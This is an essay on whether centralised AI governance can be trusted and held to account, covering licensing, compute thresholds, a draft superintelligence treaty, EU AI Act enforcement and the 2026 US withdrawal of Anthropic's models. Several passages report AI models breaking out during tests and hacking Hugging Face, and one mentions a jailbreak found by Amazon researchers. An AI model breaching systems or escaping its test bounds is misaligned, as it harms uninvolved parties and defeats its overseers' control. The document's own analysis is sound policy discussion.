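# Centralised AI Governance: Whether It Could Be Trusted to Decide Well, and How It Could Be Held to Account

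## What it means to centralise AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is centralised when one body holds most of the authority to make, apply or enforce decisions about AI. This central authority could be a head of government, a regulatory agency, a treaty organisation or a project that builds the most advanced systems.

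No body holds such authority over the whole world. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international response to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred institutions working on AI, with no hierarchy among them. But Chesterman also points out that a small number of private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Anyone proposing a central public authority therefore starts from a world in which a few companies already hold much of the power.

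A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run such models. Licensing means that nobody may develop or release a model without official permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares licensing to American regulators' approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, and lists possible checkpoints at training, at release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and at access over the internet.

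Compute matters here because it is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with data and algorithms, which people can easily share. Chips are physical objects, a few companies dominate key steps in making them, and large clusters of them use conspicuous amounts of power. Regulators can also measure the compute used in a training run by counting floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 operations as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which developers often learn only after training, whereas a regulator can check the planned compute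 beforehand.

### Degrees and kinds of centralisation

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The paper treats it as a spectrum. World trade is towards the centralised end because much of it falls under the World Trade Organization (WTO), though some arrangements are outside it. Environmental treaties are much nearer the decentralised end. The same scale applies within a country, where the alternatives to one national authority are states, provinces, courts and separate agencies.

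It helps to ask what a proposal would centralise, because three quite different powers go under the name.

One thing that can be centralised is the power to make rules. In the United States, much of the argument has been about whether federal rules should override state ones. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describes a plan for the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws as possible targets for challenge. The White House later proposed a framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It was still a proposal in July 2026. A central government can therefore take over the power to make rules while making few itself. The international equivalent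 would be a body that sets common standards for its member states, as the WTO does for trade.

Permitting releases is a stronger power, since it means deciding case by case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a national version modelled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Belfield sketches an international layer on top of national regimes. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor and certify each country's regime, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips.

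Governments can also gain this power without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order for a voluntary framework giving the government access to certain models before release. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Lee (2026) concluded from this that *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

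The third power is development itself. One government could run a national project, or several could share one. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs at secure sites. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, goes further. It argues that most of the benefit comes from giving an international project a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks), while making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, compares the project with regulated private firms. It lists less racing and better security among the gains, and concentration of power and reduced innovation among the possible drawbacks.

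These powers differ in how much the authority depends on other people. A rule-maker needs firms to comply and courts to enforce. A licensing body has a veto but no models of its own, while a development project has models it could use.

### The case for centralising

The argument begins with a mismatch between those who take a risk and those who bear the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model earns its developer 10 and carries an expected harm of 30, of which 5 falls on the developer and 25 on everyone else. The developer expects to gain 5 overall, so it releases the model, even though society as a whole can expect to lose 20. Courts can shift some of that loss back to the developer by awarding damages, but only after the harm has happened, and only up to what the developer can pay.

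A case of this sort occurred in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. But the incident also harmed Hugging Face, which had not built the model.

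Competition makes the mismatch worse. Imagine two developers who would both prefer that everyone took six more months over safety. If only one waits, it loses customers, staff and investors. If neither waits, each at least keeps its place. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each hurries whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with an outcome they like less than if both had waited. Later that July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies described much the same situation in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories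 included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The statement carries some weight because people who profit from a race have little obvious reason to invent its dangers. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept a particular restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a complaint by the politician Alex Bores that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

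Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies to the argument from competition that firms can also race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism seems plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see and that require little sacrifice. It is less convincing for a delay that might make a firm lose its lead, and Amodei does not rely on it alone. The same essay proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI-driven AI research.

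The last part of the case is geographical. Chesterman notes that if one country imposes strict rules, companies can look for a more permissive one. A dangerous model built there can do damage anywhere. How much this matters depends on how long safety work will take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would need many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an American slowdown would probably not be enough without an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A national authority might be enough if the necessary safety work can be finished within the American lead, but otherwise the largest danger would be outside its reach.

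Supporters can also argue that the task is manageable, since Belfield estimates that international governance could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He acknowledges that this argument depends on frontier progress continuing to need vast compute. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it considerably.

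Together, these arguments make a serious case for common constraints on developers, but they do not all support the same kind of institution. Many separate regulators could deal with uncompensated risk. Addressing a race requires a body that can bind all the serious competitors at once, and addressing flight to lax jurisdictions requires authority across borders. None of these arguments shows that one body should write the rules, grant the permissions and build the models.

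### What trade and environmental treaties suggest

Cihon and colleagues used the history of international institutions to identify the advantages and drawbacks of putting one body in charge. They count political power as an advantage. No body has authority over the overlaps between environmental treaties, and the results have sometimes been perverse. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and states took nearly three decades to agree an amendment to deal with them. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. That may not have been good for the environment, so the example could equally count as a drawback of centralisation.

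Efficiency is another argument for centralisation. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements require separate meetings, reports and duplicate secretariats, and poorer states struggle to keep up. In AI, scattered institutions compete for the same scarce technical experts, and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting.

However, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which opened in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. The number of parties probably explains much of the difference, so delay is a stronger objection to a large treaty organisation than to a national authority. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, gave agencies 60 days to design the framework for early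 access to models.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body may be brittle, meaning that it may fail to adapt or may fall to regulatory capture (industry steering its own regulator). Their example of failed adaptation is the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. An institution's failure is more severe when everything depends on it, and an ineffective institution that survives can block better efforts. Fragmentation offers only partial protection from capture, since rich companies and states can afford to send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends largely on how the institution is designed, and mention periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses (automatic expiry dates) as remedies.

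International bodies must also choose between having many members and having demanding rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most binding obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. The problem looks at least as hard for AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance" at the February 2026 summit. For now, a global body with strict rules would probably not include the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

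A single authority also prevents forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever of several institutions suits them. Developed countries did this when they moved intellectual property in trade from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can also break a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and obtained a ban through a new treaty.

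Some scholars prefer many centres of governance on principle. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that networks of overlapping public and private bodies may suit AI better than a hierarchy. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, where such networks managed shared resources without a single controller. Networks can also become more centralised over time, as separate trade agreements did when they grew into the WTO, though this took decades.

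Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They support each lesson with a few episodes chosen to illustrate it, so the history is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Three questions of trust

A central authority could therefore improve on what developers do on their own. Whether it would do so depends on three things.

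Officials in a central authority might not want the right policy, meaning one that does more good than harm compared with the alternatives actually available. They have careers, allies and elections to think about, and might favour a friendly company or a military advantage over public safety.

A central authority with good intentions might still not know the right policy. The governments behind the Montreal Protocol wanted to save the ozone layer, but the substitutes they encouraged warmed the climate. AI developers usually understand their models better than any official does, and the technology may change before a rule takes effect.

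A central body might not stay within its limits. One created to stop dangerous releases could use the same power to punish a critic or favour one firm, or could keep the power after the danger had passed.

Amodei wants government to have the power to block releases, but he accepts that all three worries are real. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he grants that regulators often lack the information they need, asks for protection against political favouritism, and warns that too much state power is "the road to tyranny". To address these worries, he would confine the blocking power to the four listed dangers. That narrows what an official may lawfully do, but someone must still decide whether a particular model is too dangerous.

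The case for centralising cannot settle these questions, because its premises are about developers. It shows that firms acting separately will take too much risk and that a body with power over all of them could choose less, but it doesn't show what that body would choose. Like developers, officials make decisions whose harm falls mostly on other people. This is true whether they approve a dangerous model or block a useful one that might have helped to find a medicine.

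Centralising power also makes mistakes more harmful. When there are many regulators, a developer can move away from a foolish one, and observers can compare its results with its neighbours'. Under a single authority that developers can't leave, a mistake affects everyone, and there may be no other policy in operation to help people recognise it.

The same questions apply to the executives who now decide when to release frontier models, and the answers may be no better. The case for a particular authority depends on how it compares with the people who would otherwise decide. An elected president, an expert agency, a treaty organisation and an AI development project would differ in their motives, in what they could find out and in who could stop them.

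## Who would decide, and by what right

Different people can control different parts of a decision to block a frontier model. Someone sets the threshold that determines which models the rules cover, and someone puts a particular model on the agenda. Others judge its test results, and an official then decides whether to block it. Another body may be able to veto that decision, and someone appoints all these people and can remove them.

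One of these powers can be of little use without the others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in twenty places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost every evaluation body it identified lacked the power to act on its own findings. If the body's staff conclude that a model is dangerous, someone else must decide whether to act. Control of the agenda, by contrast, can matter a great deal on its own. An official who never opens a case protects the developer without making any decision that others could challenge.

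Two detailed designs, a draft treaty that no state has adopted and a European law already in force, divide these powers very differently.

### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the banned level by mid-2025.

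The treaty would create two main bodies. An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve special inspections. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and keep a list of permitted training techniques. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them early.

The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Its members would have to reach consensus before it took any positive step, and each could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other states could join some debates, but only at the Council's invitation.

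The Director-General would set much of the agenda by proposing changes to the technical definitions and safeguards. In urgent cases the Director-General could also act alone to change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Article III leaves open whether a Council member could veto the change during those thirty days, and whether the Director-General could reissue it afterwards.

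American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would make the final decision on whether to allow a training run in the monitored range. Either side could block the run, so disagreements would be resolved in favour of caution.

With inspections, disagreement has the opposite effect. Any member state could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the Technical Body learns. The consensus rule also appears to cover findings that a state has broken the treaty. If so, the Council could not find against either founder without that founder's vote.

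The draft centralises the use of force least of all. Given credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any member state could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the Council would review them only afterwards. An American strike on a suspected Chinese data centre would therefore not need China's agreement, although an inspection would. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop states from defending themselves, and that writing the conditions down makes abuse less likely.

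The remaining member states would have very little power. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members, while the others could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that an agreement needing few signatures is quicker to change.

### The Commission under the AI Act

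The European Union has put most of the same powers in one institution. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities enforce the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those on general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

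The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training altogether. The European Commission can adjust the Act's threshold as technology changes, according to its guide *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It can also, on its own initiative, designate a model as having systemic risk (*Article 51*, official Commission edition). A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but the Commission judges the argument (Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

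A scientific panel of outside experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. Under *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then investigate but doesn't have to. The rules for the panel, on EUR-Lex, call for experts who are independent of AI providers, but their independence from the Commission, which selects them, is less clear. Each member state also has one representative on a board, but the board only advises. The AI Office must inform the board of its measures but does not need the board's consent.

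The Commission also makes the final decision. *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Either the European Parliament or the member states' ministers can veto a new threshold before it takes effect. National leaders propose the Commission's president, whom the Parliament elects, and the Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. But no member state can veto a decision about a particular model.

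It is still uncertain how the Commission will use these powers. In September 2026, after OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models committed similar breaches, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked both companies for information, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the first test of the rules. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

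Part of the difficulty is legal. The AI Act exempts research, and the models broke out during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. The Commission must decide how far its own authority extends before using it. If it decides not to act, the panel can send alerts and national authorities can make requests, but none of them can open the case in its place. The treaty's main weakness is that one government can stop almost everything. The AI Act lets a single institution act quickly, but that institution's inaction is also hard to overcome.

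### How voting rules change the outcome

Suppose a council of five votes on proposed changes to its rules, some needed and others harmful. Each member votes for a needed change with probability 0.8 and for a harmful one with probability 0.2, independently of the other members.

Under unanimity, a needed change passes with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Under simple majority rule it can pass with three, four or five votes. The chances of these are about 20, 41 and 33 per cent, which add up to 94 per cent. The same calculation for other rules, and for a council of two, gives:

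| Rule | Needed changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five of five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% |

Requiring unanimity stops almost all harmful changes, but it also stops two-thirds of the needed ones. The fifth vote makes a difference only when exactly four members are in favour, which happens for 41 per cent of needed changes and 0.64 per cent of harmful ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, requiring the fifth vote blocks 64 needed changes for every harmful one. It is therefore worth requiring only if a harmful change does more than 64 times as much damage as failing to make a needed one. By the same reasoning, requiring four votes rather than three is worthwhile only if a harmful change does more than four times as much damage.

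Requiring unanimity is careful when the existing rules are safe, but when inaction is dangerous, a veto can keep the danger in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^23 in two years, and a fixed limit would permit steadily more capable models. The draft restricts research to slow this trend. If some of that research continued anyway, the Council would have to lower the limit, and either government could veto the change.

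Scher and colleagues count consensus as a strength because it resists short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, but it also makes them equally hard to tighten. One remedy would be to let one member tighten a limit but require both to agree before loosening it. Another would be to let an emergency change stand until a majority voted it down. Either remedy would give a few people more room to act without a published rule to bind them, and a mistaken restriction could then hold up useful work for as long as the Council disagreed.

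The table also shows that if the treaty's Council grew from two members to five and kept its consensus rule, the share of needed changes that passed would fall from 64 to 33 per cent. A larger Council would represent more of the world, but its members would probably have to give up their veto for it to function.

These figures hold only if members judge independently, which real governments seldom do. If all five relied on the same tests and advisers, they might be right or wrong together. If they always voted alike, every rule would pass 80 per cent of needed changes and 20 per cent of harmful ones, and the extra members would not make decisions more accurate. Rivals such as the United States and China might instead vote against a needed change because it would help the other.

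### Four claims to the right to decide

Even a well-designed council needs legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others, as distinct from the power to do so. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish having this right from being widely believed to have it. They argue that a legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow its rules, even the ones they dislike, much as members of a club have a reason to follow the rules they agreed to. Legitimacy demands less than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would have no institutions if they supported only perfectly just ones.

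*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people believe an authority is legitimate when its decisions appear reasoned, when they can see who made them, and when someone answers for them. These tests are useful for a regulator that wants the public to comply, but they can't establish a right to rule, since an institution could publish careful reasons for decisions it had no right to make.

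The obvious argument for letting experts decide is that they are more likely to be right. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces this idea from Plato's philosopher-kings to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised. The paper objects that being good at detecting errors does not give anyone the authority to choose which errors matter. It argues against letting AI systems govern, but the objection applies equally to human experts. Engineers can estimate what a training run of 10^24 operations might produce, but Scher and colleagues set their limit there partly because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. This is a judgement about how many benefits to give up for how much safety, and technical training does not entitle anyone to make it for everybody else.

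Supporters of expert rule can answer that elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable and experts should estimate how much there is. That seems right where the estimates are fairly reliable. But experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, so whoever picks the experts may largely determine the estimate.

Elected officials can claim that citizens had an equal say in choosing them and can vote them out. The White House's review of frontier models in 2026 rests on this kind of claim. But many of the people at risk cannot vote for these officials. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers build most of the strongest models in the United States and China, while the risks reach everyone. Other governments must deal with companies they cannot license or tax. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a deep flaw in democracy as people ordinarily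 understand it, because a government answers to its own public and not to everyone its decisions affect. They also note that officials make many decisions that are far removed from elections. A citizen has almost no influence on how an AI Office employee interprets a test result, for example.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as a sufficient basis for legitimacy, so by their argument a treaty would not solve the problem of foreigners just because their governments had agreed to it. They argue that many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and that a weak state's consent may be barely voluntary if staying out would harm it too much. The draft superintelligence treaty is open to both objections. China's government was not chosen in competitive elections, and states that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to advanced AI chips and might face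 sanctions.

The best reply is that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this requirement would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. They add that weak states are the majority in most multilateral bodies. Their answer is much less reassuring for a Council that consists of two superpowers. Weaker states are also not always included when others negotiate the rules. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, and none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

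Giving everyone in the world an equal vote would avoid relying on governments, but the world has neither the institutions for a global democracy nor a shared public debate. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses a further objection from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that equal votes produce illegitimate law when people have very unequal stakes. This objection is weaker if the danger is extinction, because almost everyone would lose everything. It still applies to the burdens of preventing extinction, which would fall heavily on chip makers, AI researchers and patients waiting for new treatments.

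A citizens' assembly is a more modest way to involve the public. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred ordinary people by lot, balance the group by age, region and other traits, and give it time to hear evidence and make recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 members recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Members of a similar assembly could consider how much risk from AI is acceptable without worrying about donors or re-election.

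However, the other citizens did not choose the members and cannot remove them. The result also depends partly on chance. If the public is evenly split on a question, a random sample of a hundred will often differ from it by five percentage points or more, so two assemblies could have opposite majorities before anyone had deliberated. The organisers would still set the agenda and choose which experts the members hear. In Ireland the referendum largely met these objections, since the assembly advised and the electorate decided. That procedure could work for setting an acceptable level of risk, but it would be far too slow to decide whether to stop a training run already under way.

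### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane propose a Complex Standard, which bases an institution's legitimacy on several conditions rather than a single source of authority. Democratic states that respect rights must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and must roughly live up to its own procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check all this and to argue for different goals. An institution can fall short on some of these conditions and still be legitimate, particularly if the alternative is bad enough.

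That exception would matter for the superintelligence treaty. If Scher and colleagues are right about extinction, the treaty's benefit is enormous and the alternative could hardly be worse. If they are wrong, the treaty would restrict research and permit military strikes for very little benefit. People who disagree about the risk would therefore also disagree about the treaty's legitimacy.

Buchanan and Keohane's partial answer is that outsiders who cannot tell whether an institution works can often tell whether it is hiding something, just as a used-car buyer can notice that the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The draft treaty does rather badly on this test. The Technical Body would pass all its information to the United States and China, but other states and the public would receive detailed test results only if the Director-General thought that sharing them might be necessary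 to reduce the risk of extinction. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of training methods might help someone build what the treaty forbids. But the officials who gave that reason for withholding information would sometimes be the ones it would embarrass.

The AI Act does better on consent, since an elected parliament and 27 national governments adopted it. The scientific panel and an advisory forum, which includes industry, academics and civil society, also give outsiders a way to contribute. It is harder to judge whether the Act provides enough benefit, because the Commission has not yet used its strongest powers. The standard also fits imperfectly, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for global bodies and the Commission governs a single market.

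Their approach depends on criticism and revision over time, which suits a tariff that negotiators can change a few years later but is less suitable for decisions that nobody can reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy. The public argument about acceptable risk, and about who may act in an emergency, would have to take place before such decisions.

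## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, the United States government made a leading developer withdraw two models, although the country had not settled who could act in an AI emergency or on what grounds. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that Congress had given nobody explicit authority over the release of frontier models. A small group of officials around President Trump decided case by case, and no published rule limited their choices. Their decisions from June to November are a practical test of central authority over AI, though they cover only one administration and a handful of models.

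In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic held it back from wide release because a model that can help a hospital find holes in its own network can also help a criminal find them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the alarm early and worked with Trump's chief of staff to restore contact with the company. The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the label unlawful in August.

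### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June was a reduced version of a draft he had withdrawn, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says industry representatives had objected that a longer timeline would slow their releases.

The text in the Federal Register gives agencies 60 days to set up a two-part review. One part is a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

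The other part is the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and choose together with officials which "trusted partners" will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month.

Trump relied on his general authority as president and cited no particular statute. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives his reasons as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. Developers could, at least formally, stay out of the arrangement. But the order creates no right enforceable in court, and it describes no appeal against the NSA director's decision that a model is covered.

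The sentence in the order that disclaims licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. An agency that already had the power to block a model could therefore use that power without breaching the order.

The website Just Security published two critiques of the order within a week of its signing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had created the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass the courts and ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final choice. A compulsory system with published rules would partly meet both objections.

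### The instruction to stop publishing

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology already had a unit that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order does not name CAISI and gives the key judgement to the NSA. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites anonymous Wall Street Journal sources who said that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies were putting the order into effect. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

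Officials probably needed no new authority to have the centre publish its reports, because it is part of the executive branch. They said that agencies were still implementing the order, but that reason no longer held once agencies finished the work, reportedly in early August. The centre was still not publishing in November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described its condition. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August.

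The centre can have good reasons to hold some results back for a while. For example, attackers can learn where to look from a report that describes an unfixed weakness. But the centre could delay those details and still publish its methods and general conclusions. Without those methods and conclusions, outsiders had little independent evidence for judging what the government did to Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

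On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending software. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, but any such approval lasted three days.

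Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then called a meeting. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the participants in about a day of discussions, with other officials joining for parts of it.

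Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened on 12 June. An official described hours of unsuccessful attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Neither account comes with a record that would settle the matter.

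Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included the company's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

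Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He invoked a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used, according to an expert whom Reuters consulted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

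It is less clear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends requests and receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

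The department's best answer is probably that distillation extracts part of the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules do not treat handing over finished software as this kind of export. That reply seems strong, but it relies on an analogy, and the power in question has never been used.

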